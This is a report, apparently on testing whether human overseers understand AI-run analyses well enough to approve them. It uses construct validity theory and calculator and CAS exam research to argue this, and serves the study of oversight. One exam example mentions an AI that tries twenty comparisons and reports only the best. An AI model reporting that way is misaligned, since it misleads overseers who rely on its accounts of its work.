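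More capable AI might make errors too rare to matter. Lin and colleagues reply that rarer errors give people less practice, so people become worse at catching those that remain. This is a good reason to expect understanding to fade, but it doesn't show that preserving it is worth the effort. If an AI makes one serious error in 10,000 analyses and an overseer catches half of these errors, it takes 20,000 reviews on average to prevent one bad approval. That would be a waste of time for changes an engineer can undo in a minute, but it could be well worth it if a single error might kill someone.

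### Whether a team can understand together

Large projects already divide understanding among people, and Lin and colleagues accept that a group, as well as an individual, can have the capacity for oversight. For the Riemann proof, for example, number theorists could vouch for the statement, Lean experts for the checkers, and many people with powerful computers for the compilation. No one had to do all three, because the formal statement specified exactly how the parts fitted together.

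In other work, a team can have all the knowledge it needs to reject the AI's conclusion and still approve it. Suppose an engineer knows that the new procedure caused the 12 crashes but thinks they are irrelevant to the error rate. A statistician on the same team knows that missing runs can distort a comparison but has never heard about the crashes. Both may approve the conclusion. The team understands the analysis only if somebody brings the two facts together. That person could know less than the engineer about the procedure and less than the statistician about missing data, but must know enough about both to ask whether the crashes distorted the comparison.

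Lumbroso describes a similar division of work, in which AI collaborators built a mobile app while he supervised its purpose without reading the code. He could *verify* reasons about purpose by checking whether the app let people do what he intended. Reasons about the code were only *legible* and *contestable* to him, meaning he could read them and see what would overturn them, but someone else would have to check them. He presents this as an illustration, not as evidence that the method works. The method would not protect him from a security flaw that never shows up in ordinary use unless someone on the team read the code.

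### What each kind of task calls for

The argument that approving work requires understanding it therefore holds for some kinds of work and not others. How much an overseer needs to understand depends on what else can catch a mistake and how bad it would be to miss one.

| Kind of task | Example | What the overseer needs to understand |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap check settles the answer | An eigenvector | How to do the check, and whether it answers the question |
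| A machine checks the work against a formal statement | A proof in Lean | The statement and its definitions, but not the proof |
| Failures are visible, easy to count and easy to undo | A routine change to a program | What failure looks like, how often reviewers miss it and how to undo it |
| The conclusion depends on judging the evidence | The crashed-runs analysis | What the conclusion depends on and what would reverse it |
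| The work is new and a mistake would be hard to undo | Safety research that decides whether a company releases an AI system | Nearly enough to do the work, either alone or in a team where someone knows how the parts fit together |

Tasks don't come with these labels. A quick check seems enough for the crashed-runs write-up, because anyone can recalculate its two percentages. An overseer who relies on that check will find the percentages correct and approve the worse procedure. So even people who oversee easily checked work need to know what the check leaves out.

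## Construct validity: what a test score can show

An examiner can't observe understanding directly and has to infer it from a score. Psychologists have worked on this kind of inference for more than seventy years, because they can't directly observe intelligence, anxiety and many of the other qualities they want to measure. They call such a quality a *construct*. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the construct.

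### Arguing from a score to something unseen

Some tests need little theory. An airline that wants to predict which applicants will finish pilot training can test them, wait, and see who finishes. Psychologists call the outcome a test should predict its *criterion*. Understanding has no such criterion. A manager's opinion of who understands the work may be no more accurate than the test, and an overseer who has never approved a bad analysis may not have been sent one.

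*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". In one of its examples, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no linear relation.) Using the test to predict sweating requires no further explanation of the scores, but anyone who claims that it measures proneness to anxiety has to rule out other explanations, such as academic ambition. The other correlations in the example fit anxiety much better than ambition. The scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the students are and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

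Cronbach and Meehl called the system of expected relations around a construct its *nomological network*. An examiner who tests overseers needs at least a small one. For example, overseers who understand why dropped runs matter should change their verdict when the cause of the crashes changes. People with statistical training should do better on average than people without it. Scores should rise after a good course on missing data and have little to do with typing speed. If these predictions keep failing, the examiner has to give up the claim that the test measures understanding.

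A predicted difference between groups can also turn out too large. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a scale of attitudes to the church. Churchgoers should score higher on it than other people, but with some overlap, because the scale is not meant to measure attendance. Likewise, if every statistician outscored every engineer, the overseer test might be measuring statistical vocabulary.

Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching applies directly to AI help. If coaching raises a pupil's score on a test of intellectual ability without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure, but coaching that improves both is no threat to the test. An afternoon spent learning about missing data from an AI assistant can improve a student's work as well as their score, whereas using the assistant during the examination may raise only the score. Cronbach and Meehl add that if a temporary influence can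 change scores greatly, little can be inferred from a score about how the person typically behaves.

Their method works only if people agree on what the construct is. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test is valid can count against it for the first. Examiners could disagree about overseers in the same way, since one who believes that a constantly available tool is part of a person's mind would accept answers given with an assistant as evidence of understanding, and another would not. More data won't settle this disagreement, so an examiner has to say in advance what "understanding" includes.

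### Too much in the score, or too little

Cronbach and Meehl treated construct validity as one of four types of validity. Messick (1987), in *Validity*, argued that it is the only type and that it requires several lines of evidence. Messick, whose account is best known from a 1989 handbook chapter, identified two main threats to validity. *Construct-irrelevant variance* is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. *Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct.

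An AI assistant can cause the first problem. Suppose that overseers who understand the work answer 90% of questions correctly on their own, and the rest answer 20%. With an assistant, the rates are 98% and 95%. On a ten-question test, the average scores would be:

| | Without an assistant | With an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Understands the work | 9.0 | 9.8 |
| Does not understand it | 2.0 | 9.5 |

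If only some candidates have an assistant, those who use one without understanding the work will on average outscore those who understand it but work alone. If everyone has one, unequal access no longer affects scores, but the gap between candidates who understand the work and those who don't shrinks from 7 points to 0.3, and a slightly better assistant could easily close it.

Tests were too narrow long before AI. Osano cites Bergqvist's 2007 finding that students could solve most of the exam tasks studied by imitating familiar methods. Even a question about concepts can fail to measure the construct, because students often learn to state the formal definition of a limit without being able to use it in a proof. An overseer test that asked only for a definition of missing data would have the same weakness.

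Examiners can sometimes estimate how much of the variation in scores is irrelevant to what a test is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, which they define as independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate 0.40 with scores on a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of their reliable variation (0.40 squared) has nothing to do with creativity. An examiner could do the same calculation using the correlation between overseers' scores and their fluency in English.

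Messick also held that validity covers the consequences of using a test. Suppose an overseer test fails a high proportion of people who write English as a second language. If raters are rewarding polished prose, the scores are wrong. If these overseers have had less training in statistics, the scores may be right, and the organisation must decide what to do about the training. Messick presented his theory as a grid, with evidence and consequences as the rows and the interpretation and use of scores as the columns. Shepard (2016) considers the grid a mistake because it led people to separate aspects of validity that belong together. The language example supports her, because the examiner would discover the fault in the scores by looking at their consequences.

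### How much evidence an assistant removes

The rates in the table also show how far a single correct answer should change an examiner's mind. Suppose the examiner again starts from even odds that the overseer understands the work. Without an assistant, the probability after a correct answer is

0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 0.45 / 0.55 = 82%.

With an assistant it is

0.5 × 0.98 / (0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.49 / 0.965 = 51%.

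The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates, called the *likelihood ratio*. Without an assistant the ratio is 4.5, so a correct answer multiplies the odds of understanding by 4.5. With an assistant it is 1.03, which is close to 1, the value at which a correct answer provides no evidence.

Asking more questions helps only slowly when an overseer can use an assistant. Without one, two correct answers raise the probability of understanding to 95%. With one, the overseer would need 49 correct answers in a row to reach the 82% that a single unaided answer gave. Only 37% of overseers who understand the work would manage that, compared with 8% of those who don't. The calculation also overstates what later answers add, because it treats each answer as independent evidence, and an assistant that can handle one question about missing data can probably handle the next.

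When test-takers have an assistant, a wrong answer is more informative than a right one. It lowers the probability of understanding from 50% to 29%. But only 3.5% of answers would be wrong, so the examiner would rarely see one.

These rates are invented, and a question that the assistant often gets wrong would give better evidence of understanding. If, with an assistant, 80% of students who understand the work and 40% of those who don't answered such a question correctly, a correct answer would raise the probability that a student understands to 67%. Osano describes assisted performance as the joint product of a student's competence and the machine's help, and concludes that it is still meaningful but no longer supports the same inference about the student.

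### Whether understanding has to exist

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct by its place in a network of relations. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose a simpler account in *The Concept of Validity*, where a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlation is not enough under this account. Shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it is not a valid measure of reading ability because reading better doesn't make a child's feet bigger.

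On this view, if there is no such thing as understanding, no test can measure it, even if the scores fit a theory well. The implications for overseers depend on the dispute between Hazlett and Hills about the abilities that come with understanding. Hazlett holds that understanding produces these abilities, which would give a test a cause to measure. Hills holds that they are part of understanding. In that case, "understanding" may be more like socio-economic status, which researchers put together from income, education and occupation. Status defined this way doesn't cause a person's income, because income is part of it.

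An examiner can avoid the dispute by making narrower claims. For example, an examiner could claim that people differ in their ability to spot missing runs, and that this difference affects their answers to a particular question. That is easier to defend than a claim about a single quantity called understanding. An employer would also learn more from a separate result for each ability than from a total.

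If understanding causes the small difference between 98% and 95%, the assisted test meets both conditions of the causal definition and is valid, though almost useless. So an examiner who accepts the definition still has to ask how strongly understanding affects the scores.

Borsboom and colleagues want validation research to study the processes by which an attribute affects the scores, rather than the attribute's relations with other attributes. The two camps agree on at least one practice, which is watching people take the test. Cronbach and Meehl recommend it because people's errors on a mathematics test, for example, may show that many of them misread the questions. An examiner could ask overseers to think aloud as they work through an analysis. If an overseer pastes the question into an assistant and copies out the reply, the examiner can see that the answer depended little on the overseer's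 understanding.

### From a performance to a decision

Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that the literature explained how to collect evidence much better than it explained which evidence a particular case needs. He proposed spelling out the reasoning from the performance to the conclusion, then looking for evidence on each step. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, describe four steps in his later work: from the performance to a score, from the score to the wider domain of the test, from that domain to real work, and from real work to a decision. *The interpretation-use argument* quotes his caution that these are "intended as examples and not as a checklist".

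Suppose an examiner gives overseers ten short write-ups of AI-run analyses, including the crashed-runs example, and lets them use a calculator but no AI assistant. The overseers approve each conclusion, reject it or ask for more information, and explain why. A rater awards one mark for each write-up if both the decision and the reason are right. Anyone who scores seven or more may approve AI-run analyses alone for the next two years.

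**From performance to score.** The answer key may be wrong. If the key lists "reject" as the correct answer to the crashed-runs example, an overseer who asks why the runs crashed gets no mark for the best answer available. Raters may also reward confident writing. The examiner can ask several experts to agree on the key, train the raters, and have two of them mark each test paper independently.

**From score to the wider domain.** Ten write-ups are a small sample of the analyses an overseer might meet. Someone who would judge 60% of those analyses correctly has a 38% chance of passing with seven or more, and someone who would judge 80% correctly has a 12% chance of failing. With 40 write-ups and a pass mark of 28, those chances fall to 13% and 4%. But if every write-up is about missing runs, even a longer test won't measure how well someone spots other kinds of error.

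**From the test to real work.** Overseers who catch errors in a test may miss them at work. During the test, they know that some of the write-ups are faulty, and they have time to read them. At work, they may have forty analyses to review, most of them sound, and an assistant that explains why each one is right. Cook and Hatala raise the same issue about medical simulations, which examiners use to learn how people will perform in real life. Cook and Hatala list comparisons between experts and novices as one kind of evidence that scores reflect real performance. But experts differ from novices in many ways, including vocabulary, so it would be better to check whether high scorers later catch more errors in real analyses.

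**From real work to a decision.** A decision based on an accurate score can still be wrong. Seven out of ten may be enough for some kinds of work but not for others. Granting a two-year permit also assumes that the overseer's skill will last that long. Cook and Hatala compare educational tests with the prostate-specific antigen test, a blood test for prostate cancer. It is strongly associated with the disease, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and often to treatment that doesn't help. They also repeat a rule that doctors are taught, which is not to order a test if the result won't change the patient's care. If an organisation will let an overseer approve analyses whatever the score, it has no reason to hold the examination.

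Cook and Hatala advise testing the most doubtful assumptions first. Here the most doubtful one is the step from the examination to real work, but an examiner may be tempted to focus on agreement between raters because it is easier to measure. Evidence for one step can't make up for a gap in another. For example, *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* evaluates a checklist for preparing a surgical robot. More than 50 experts from 13 countries agreed on the checklist's content, and independent raters scored performances on a working robot. The paper finds that the step to a decision is the least developed, and concludes that the evidence supports using the checklist for training but not yet for accreditation.

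### What a ban on the assistant leaves out

Banning the assistant removes the largest source of construct-irrelevant variance if candidates obey. If a quarter of them secretly use it, whether or not they understand the work, a correct answer raises the probability that a candidate understands the work to 70%, instead of the 82% it would be if everyone obeyed.

Even a ban that everyone obeys can make the test too narrow. If overseers do their real work with an assistant, they need to know what to ask it, notice when its explanation doesn't match the logs, and recognise when to stop relying on it. An unaided test doesn't measure these skills. A ban on every tool can also make scores depend on skills the test isn't meant to measure. If overseers have to divide 22 by 212 by hand, someone who knows why the crashed runs matter may lose the mark through an arithmetic slip.

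Shepard argues that a test's purpose always frames its design, and that validation should therefore evaluate the test for particular uses. To support the claim that an overseer understands an analysis well enough to check the system that produced it, an examiner should exclude that system and its copies but can allow a calculator and the log of runs. If the claim is instead that the overseer approves few bad analyses in normal working conditions, the examiner should provide the usual tools and count the mistakes, but the result will describe the overseer and the assistant together.

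An employer may need both assisted and unaided test results. Suppose two overseers each catch eight of ten faulty analyses with an assistant, but without it one catches seven and the other three. Only the unaided scores suggest that the first would do much better if the assistant missed a fault. They don't show whether either overseer would resist a confident but wrong explanation. To find that out, the examiner has to let them use an assistant and include cases where it is wrong.

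### Comparing several traits by several methods

A written test and an oral examination may both measure how well overseers express themselves, so good results in both may not show that they understand the material. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published a way to check for this, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*. The examiner measures at least two traits by at least two methods and compares the correlations among all the measures.

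For overseers, the traits could be understanding and fluency, and the methods could be a written test and an oral examination. Raters give each performance one score for whether the reasoning is right and another for how well the overseer expresses it. The table shows two sets of invented correlations.

| Scores compared | The scores separate the traits | The scores mostly reflect the method |
|---|---|---|
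| Understanding in writing and understanding in speech | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Fluency in writing and fluency in speech | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Understanding and fluency, both in writing | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Understanding and fluency, both in speech | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Understanding by one method and fluency by the other | 0.20 | 0.20 |

In the middle column, two measures of the same trait agree even though the methods differ (*convergent* evidence), and measures of different traits agree less (*discriminant* evidence). In the right-hand column, an overseer's written score for understanding predicts their written fluency much better than it predicts their understanding in the oral examination, so the examiner should not treat the written score as a measure of understanding.

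The methods have to be independent, and an assistant can undermine this. Suppose overseers take both the written test and the oral examination from home, and some of them secretly use an assistant's answers. Those overseers will do well in both, so the scores for understanding will agree because of the assistant, whether or not the overseers understand the material. The examiner needs at least one method in which overseers can't use an assistant.

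The comparison also needs many people. With 20 overseers, the 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.60 runs from about 0.21 to 0.82, so the examiner could not reliably tell the two patterns apart. With 200 overseers, the interval narrows to between 0.50 and 0.68. Few organisations have that many people doing the same oversight job, so most would have to share a test or rely on one that somebody else has studied with similar overseers.

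### Setting the pass mark

Even a good measure of understanding doesn't determine how much understanding is enough to pass. *Angoff's method* is a common way to choose the pass mark. A panel of people who know the job imagines overseers who are only just good enough to approve analyses on their own. For each question, every panellist estimates what share of these borderline overseers would answer correctly. Each panellist's estimates add up to the score they expect a borderline overseer to get, and the examiner averages these totals to set the pass mark.

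For the ten write-ups, one panellist might expect 80% of borderline overseers to see the problem with the crashed runs, but only 40% to notice that an AI had tried twenty comparisons and reported the best. If three panellists' totals are 5.6, 6.8 and 8.0, the average is 6.8 and the examiner sets the pass mark at seven.

The calculation is less exact than it looks because it rests on guesses about hypothetical candidates. The first panellist alone would have set the pass mark at six, and the third at eight. An overseer who judges 60% of analyses correctly has a 63% chance of passing with a mark of six and a 17% chance with a mark of eight. Showing the panel how real candidates did on each question can correct some bad guesses, but it can't settle how to weigh failing a competent overseer against passing an incompetent one, which depends on the harm a bad approval could do.

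A pass mark chosen for an unaided test also stops working if candidates use an assistant. At the rates used earlier, and treating the questions as independent, fewer than one in 1,000 candidates who don't understand the work would score seven or more out of ten on their own, but 99.9% would with an assistant. Raising the pass mark to ten would still pass 60% of the assisted candidates who don't understand, and would fail 18% of those who do.

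An examiner who follows Lin and colleagues and sets separate pass marks for verification, reconstruction and boundary awareness will need a longer test. If each part has only three questions and requires two correct answers to pass, someone who gets 80% of such questions right would fail at least one part 28% of the time.

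## Calculators and computer algebra in examinations

This report has so far used invented rates to show how an AI assistant affects a test. For calculators, the rates have been measured, because testing organisations gave the same questions to people with and without one. Computer algebra systems (CAS) do more of the mathematics than calculators do, and examiners who allowed them had to rethink many of their questions.

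### Learning with a calculator and doing without it

*Effects of Hand-held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) pooled 79 research reports on calculators in schools. In every grade except Grade 4, average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons became better at working with pencil and paper. In Grade 4, when American pupils are nine or ten, sustained calculator use seemed to hold back average pupils' basic skills.

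Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, updated this work with 53 studies from 1984 to mid-2000. (Her 2003 journal version covers 54.) She separated the studies that allowed calculators in the test from those that did not. When calculators were allowed, pupils in every grade and at every ability level did significantly better at both calculation and problem solving. This result is hard to interpret because a calculator prevents arithmetic slips whether or not the lessons taught the pupil anything.

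The tests without calculators are more informative. Low-ability pupils in all grades, and average pupils in high school, did better at pencil-and-paper work if they had used calculators in class. For average pupils in earlier grades and high-ability pupils in all grades, using calculators made no difference to calculation. Problem solving improved in all grades. In Salomon and colleagues' terms, these are effects *of* the calculator, whereas the tests that allowed calculators measured effects *with* it.

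Ellington had too little data to show whether pupils kept their skills over time, and could not analyse whether they applied them to new kinds of problem. An examiner of overseers would want to know both. Ellington's main results also come from classes that added calculators to traditional teaching. The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that reviews evidence on teaching, similarly says in *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* that calculators help if pupils learn mental methods alongside them. Overseers who hand their analyses to an AI are usually not being taught the methods at the same time, so these reassuring results may not apply to them.

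### Questions that a calculator changes

An average over a whole test can hide a question that calculators have made useless. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether candidates can spot a pattern, and asks for the last digit of 3⁸. The last digits of the powers of 3 run 3, 9, 7, 1 and then repeat, so the eighth power ends in 1. A candidate with a calculator can ignore the pattern and read the answer off 6,561. Changing 3⁸ to 3⁸⁰ prevents this, because an ordinary calculator shows only the first few digits of such a large number. A computer algebra system prints all 39 digits, so the examiner might next ask which powers of 3 end in 1, but an AI assistant can answer that too.

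In experiments on American tests, calculators affected results on some questions but made little difference on many others. Morgan and Stevens (1991), in *Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use on the Advanced Placement Calculus Examinations*, reported on nearly 7,000 students who answered 40 calculus questions designed not to need a calculator. About half the students were allowed to use one, and it made a substantial difference on only three questions. However, scores were more reliable for students without calculators, meaning that their results on different questions agreed more closely.

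The SAT, an American university admissions test, raised the same problem on a larger scale. Lawrence and Dorans (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, compared 46,637 students who used calculators with 45,765 who did not. They identified questions that became unsuitable once calculators were allowed, because answering them with a calculator took quite different skills from those the questions were written to measure.

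Lawrence and Dorans also found a problem with comparing scores across different versions of a test. Testers often include some of the same questions, known as an *anchor*, in both versions to see whether one group of candidates is more able than the other. Suppose one group averages 12 out of 20 on the anchor without calculators and another averages 14 with them. The tester may conclude that the second group is more able, although the calculators could account for the whole difference. Based on a trial with 3,760 high-school students, Lawrence and Dorans insisted that both groups answer the anchor under the same conditions. This is harder to arrange with AI assistants. If overseers are allowed to use an assistant and its model improves between two sittings, their scores on identical questions can rise even if their understanding hasn't changed.

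A calculator can also make a question a better test of reasoning. For *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning*, Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell (1995) gave 70 SAT questions to students from 275 high schools and let a random half use calculators. Depending on the question, the calculator raised scores, lowered them or made no difference, and it could either increase or decrease the question's validity as a measure of reasoning. Validity probably rose where candidates who reasoned correctly had been losing marks through bad arithmetic, and fell where the calculator let candidates bypass the reasoning, as with 3⁸. The effects appeared in both easy and hard questions. Students who routinely used calculators in class tests gained more than the others, so even with equal access, some of the difference in scores came from practice with the tool.

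### The GRE experiment

The most detailed results come from the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which universities use to select postgraduates. Bridgeman, Cline and Levin (2008), in *Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions*, tested whether an on-screen calculator would change the difficulty of existing questions. Their own summary appears in Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*. The study used six tests of 28 questions, each offered with and without the calculator, which gave 12 groups of about 1,100 people. The 13,159 participants had just taken the real GRE and volunteered to continue. A computer assigned them to groups at random, and the 100 who did best relative to their real scores each won $250.

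For 109 of the 168 questions, the share of correct answers with and without the calculator differed by no more than two percentage points. The difference exceeded five points for only 15 questions. With the calculator, men's average scores rose from 642 to 654 and women's from 563 to 574, on a scale from 200 to 800. The questions emphasised reasoning and needed little calculation, so the calculator replaced work that was not meant to matter. Three experienced question writers had predicted fairly accurately which questions the calculator would affect. The questions they picked typically became three or four percentage points easier.

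The small effect of a calculator is no reason to expect a small effect from an AI assistant, because an assistant also does the reasoning. An examiner can still use the same method, giving an assistant to a random half of a group and comparing the results question by question. With 1,100 people in each half, chance can easily shift the difference on one question by four percentage points, and with 20 overseers in each, by about 30. A shift of 30 points would hide most calculator effects, but an assistant that lifts people who don't understand from 20% to 95%, as in the earlier example, would still have a visible effect.

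Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a tool differ from those who don't. On one GRE question, 71% of test takers who switched the calculator on were right, against 27% of those who left it off. But the users had much higher scores on the real test, 657 against 567, so they would probably have done better without it. On another question, the users had slightly lower scores on the real test, 593 against 611, yet 84% of them were right, against 66% of the rest. That is better evidence of a benefit, though not proof, because people who don't know what to calculate may leave the calculator off.

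*Calculator Access, Use, and Type in Relation to Performance on the SAT* (Scheuneman, Camara and colleagues, 2002) has the same difficulty. Candidates who reported using a calculator on a third to a half of the questions appeared to do better than those who used it more or less often. Moderate use may have helped them, or stronger candidates may have known when a calculator was worth the time.

Habits also changed after the experiment. On 86 of the 168 questions in 2003, fewer than a fifth of the participants who had a calculator used it. Wendler and Bridgeman include a later study by Yigal Attali of the live test in 2012, a year after the calculator became a regular part of it, when candidates used it for about 75% of their answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the questions had changed and the scores now counted. Still, a trial with people new to a tool may be a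 poor guide to how they will use it once they are used to it.

### Five kinds of question

The College Board's *SAT Calculator Policy* allows graphing calculators but bans any device with a computer algebra system (CAS), which can factor an expression or solve an equation symbolically. Examiners who allow CAS have to decide which of their old questions are still worth asking.

Kokol-Voljc, in *Exam questions when using CAS for school mathematics teaching*, classifies traditional questions by what they still reveal about a student. Some are unaffected, such as one in which students have to explain why the prime factorization of the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 10 has one 7, two 5s, four 3s and eight 2s. Software can produce the factors but not the explanation, which is that 5 divides both 5 and 10, 9 contributes two 3s, and so on.

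Software changes what other questions test. One example is to find the cylindrical can that holds 0.2 litres and uses the least metal. The student has to express the area of metal in terms of the radius *r*, which gives 2π*r*² + 400/*r* in square centimetres, and then find where it is smallest, which is at a radius of about 3.2 cm and a height of twice that. The second step takes most of the time by hand but only seconds with software, so the marks can go to setting up the expression. Kokol-Voljc warns teachers against simply making the numbers or functions more complicated now that software can handle them. A question with a more complicated function still tests technique, which the software now supplies.

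A third class of questions loses nearly all its value, and Kokol-Voljc thinks they were never good questions. Some reward knowing a special trick for an awkward integral, and others ask for the derivative of a given function at a given point. With CAS, they test only whether the student can operate the software.

Kokol-Voljc would keep questions that test basic skills, such as simplifying an algebraic fraction, even though the software returns the answer at once. To enter a fraction correctly, a student has to see how the expression is built. A student who wants (*x* + 2)/(*x* − 3) but leaves out the brackets gets *x* + 2/*x* − 3. When *x* is 4, the intended expression equals 6 and the other equals 1.5.

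The last class consists of "rediscovered" questions, which teachers had seldom used because they have many possible answers and are hard to mark. For instance, students might invent three word problems that lead to the equation 7*x*² − 4*xt* − 2 = 0, or find when two moving objects meet by as many methods as they can.

A small change of wording can move a question from one class to another. Once CAS is allowed, "Compute the first derivative of this function at this point" is worthless as a test, but "What is the slope of the curve at this point?" is still useful, because the student has to know that the derivative gives the slope before they can tell the software what to do. The software does the same work for both questions. For the curve *y* = *x*² sin *x* at *x* = π, for example, both answers are −π².

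That defence fails if the student has an AI assistant, which accepts either wording and returns −π² both times. The assistant can also explain the factors of 7 × 5² × 3⁴ × 2⁸ and invent the word problems. Kokol-Voljc's classes therefore depend on the tool as well as the question, and an examiner has to sort the questions again when the tool changes.

### How much of the answer the tool supplies

Kokol-Voljc also presents a scheme by Bernhard Kutzler, which sorts questions by how the student uses the software. Using it may be the main activity (*primary* use) or a minor one (*secondary* use), and may require superficial knowledge of the software (*routine*) or detailed knowledge (*advanced*). A final category covers questions for which the software is no help (*no use*). Kokol-Voljc suggests that questions with secondary routine use or no use test mathematical ability best, followed by secondary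 advanced, primary advanced and, last, primary routine use. She offers no data for this ranking.

One secondary advanced question shows why the part outside the software matters. Trucks travel in a convoy at *v* kilometres an hour. Each needs a gap ahead of at least *v*²/100 metres for braking plus *v*/4 metres for the driver's reaction time. At what speed will the most trucks pass a point on the road in a given time?

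A student who divides the speed by the gap and uses the software to maximise the result will find that the trucks should go as slowly as possible. The calculation is correct, but the model is wrong because it leaves out the trucks' length. If each truck is 16 metres long, the quantity to maximise is *v*/(16 + *v*/4 + *v*²/100), and the best speed is 40 kilometres an hour. The question doesn't mention the length, so the student has to notice that it is missing, just as an overseer has to notice the 12 dropped runs.

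### The Victorian examinations

The Australian state of Victoria has let students use computer algebra systems (CAS) in its final school examinations for two decades. About 16,000 students a year take the intermediate subject, Mathematical Methods, which many university courses require. Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey (2022) describe the change in *Evolution over Two Decades of CAS-Active Senior Secondary Mathematics Curriculum and Assessment*. Leigh-Lancaster managed mathematics at the state's curriculum authority and played a key role in getting the policy adopted. Stacey led the main research on the pilot, with support from the distributors of three brands of calculator. They consulted four teachers who had also worked on the change for years. All six wanted the change to succeed, so the difficulties they report deserve more weight than their praise.

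Victoria had introduced graphics calculators quickly. In 1997 it permitted them in the calculus subjects, and examiners tried to write questions that gave no advantage to students who had one. A year later, examiners assumed that every student had one. Computer algebra systems (CAS) would have changed the questions too much for this approach, so the state started a pilot in three schools, each using a different brand. Students in the pilot followed a modified course and sat separate examinations, which shared about three-quarters of their questions with the standard examinations where possible. From 2006 the two courses ran in parallel across the state. By 2009 about half of the intermediate students were taking the CAS version, and in 2010 it became the only version offered.

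Some teachers and universities feared that students with computer algebra systems would not learn to do algebra by hand, so from 2006 students in the intermediate and advanced subjects sat two papers. Examination 1 lasts an hour, carries 40 marks and allows no technology. Examination 2 lasts two hours, carries 80 marks and is written for students who have the approved technology. Most teachers supported this arrangement, a large minority wanted technology in both papers, and very few wanted no technology. Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey believe the public might not have trusted the results without the technology-free paper.

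The shared technology-free paper also made it possible to test the original fear. From 2006 to 2009, students from the CAS course and students who used graphics calculators answered the same questions by hand. The results gave no evidence that the CAS students had weaker by-hand skills. However, schools were not assigned to the two courses at random, and those that moved to CAS early may have had keener or better-prepared teachers. Both groups also knew that they would face a paper without technology, so they had a reason to practise. The finding supports using CAS together with such a paper, but it doesn't show what would have happened to by-hand skills if nobody had tested them.

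An exam that bans the technology can still test more than arithmetic. In a 2021 question from the advanced subject's Examination 1, a sample of 25 light globes had an average lifetime of 250 weeks, and students had to find an approximate confidence interval for the true average. They were given the population standard deviation, 10 weeks, and the fact that a standard normal variable lies between −1.96 and 1.96 with probability 0.95. Dividing 10 by the square root of 25 and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.92, so the interval is 250 ± 3.92 weeks. The arithmetic is easy, but students had to know how to combine the numbers, which a single CAS command would have done for them.

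### How the questions changed

In the papers that assume technology, questions became more general. Students now often get a function with an unknown constant, called a *parameter*, instead of a particular function, and have to work out how the answer depends on it. Leigh-Lancaster and Stacey give three multiple-choice questions on similar material. In 2004, before CAS was standard, students were given the full rule for a function and asked to identify a feature of its graph, and 85% got it right. In 2011 the equation contained a parameter, and 52% got it right. In 2012 the question gave only the general type of function and some information about its turning points, and 34% got it right.

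A simpler question of the 2011 kind would be to find the values of *w* for which *x*³ − 3*x* + *w* = 0 has only one real solution. The obvious approach is to have the software solve for *x*, and many of the students in 2011 did the same with their question. Handheld devices of the time got stuck, and more powerful software returned a long formula with complex numbers. A student who pictures the curve can see that changing *w* slides it up or down. Its turning points are at heights *w* + 2 and *w* − 2, so it crosses the *x*-axis only once if *w* is greater than 2 or less than −2. The software can help by animating the curve, but only if the student knows what to look for.

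The fall from 85% to 34% is not a controlled comparison, because different students answered different questions in different years, and the examiners may have made the later ones harder in other ways. All four teachers nevertheless thought the questions had become more demanding, and were concerned to varying degrees that the intermediate subject might stop suiting the students it was meant for. An examiner who makes questions harder so that a tool can't answer them can end up with a test that few people pass, even among those who understand what they need to know.

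The teachers disagreed about what else had been lost. One welcomed the increase in questions that require students to set up a problem from the beginning, but felt that the mathematics behind the derivative was disappearing. The same teacher saw little point in a 2019 question that asked for an expression equal to log*ₓ*(*y*) + log*𝓏*(*y*), because students could test the most likely options on the device. Another thought the question still valuable because students who knew how to change the base of a logarithm would finish much sooner, but in that case it measures understanding only because time is short.

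Students also adapted. Many brought in files they had prepared on their devices, with templates for the standard questions, and some had programs that solved particular types of problem. A student may learn a lot by writing such a program, but a friend who copies it may score just as well. Examiners had to keep track of new apps as well as new devices, and in the early years experts in each approved brand checked the exam paper for unfair advantages.

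On one recent question, many students used the calculator to solve a set of simultaneous equations that they could have solved quickly by hand. The calculator sometimes took a very long time, and some models produced no answer. One of the teachers now encourages students to look for the quickest method, even if it doesn't involve CAS, and to have another method in mind in case the first fails.

### Letting markers see the working

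When a device does the calculation, examiners have to decide what counts as working. In Victoria, students must show their working for any question worth more than one mark, and the marks broadly follow three steps: formulating the problem, computing the answer and interpreting it. Some students avoided CAS in Examination 2 because they feared losing marks for working they had not done by hand. Their teacher now shows them how to write down the mathematics that justifies a solution without listing the keys they pressed.

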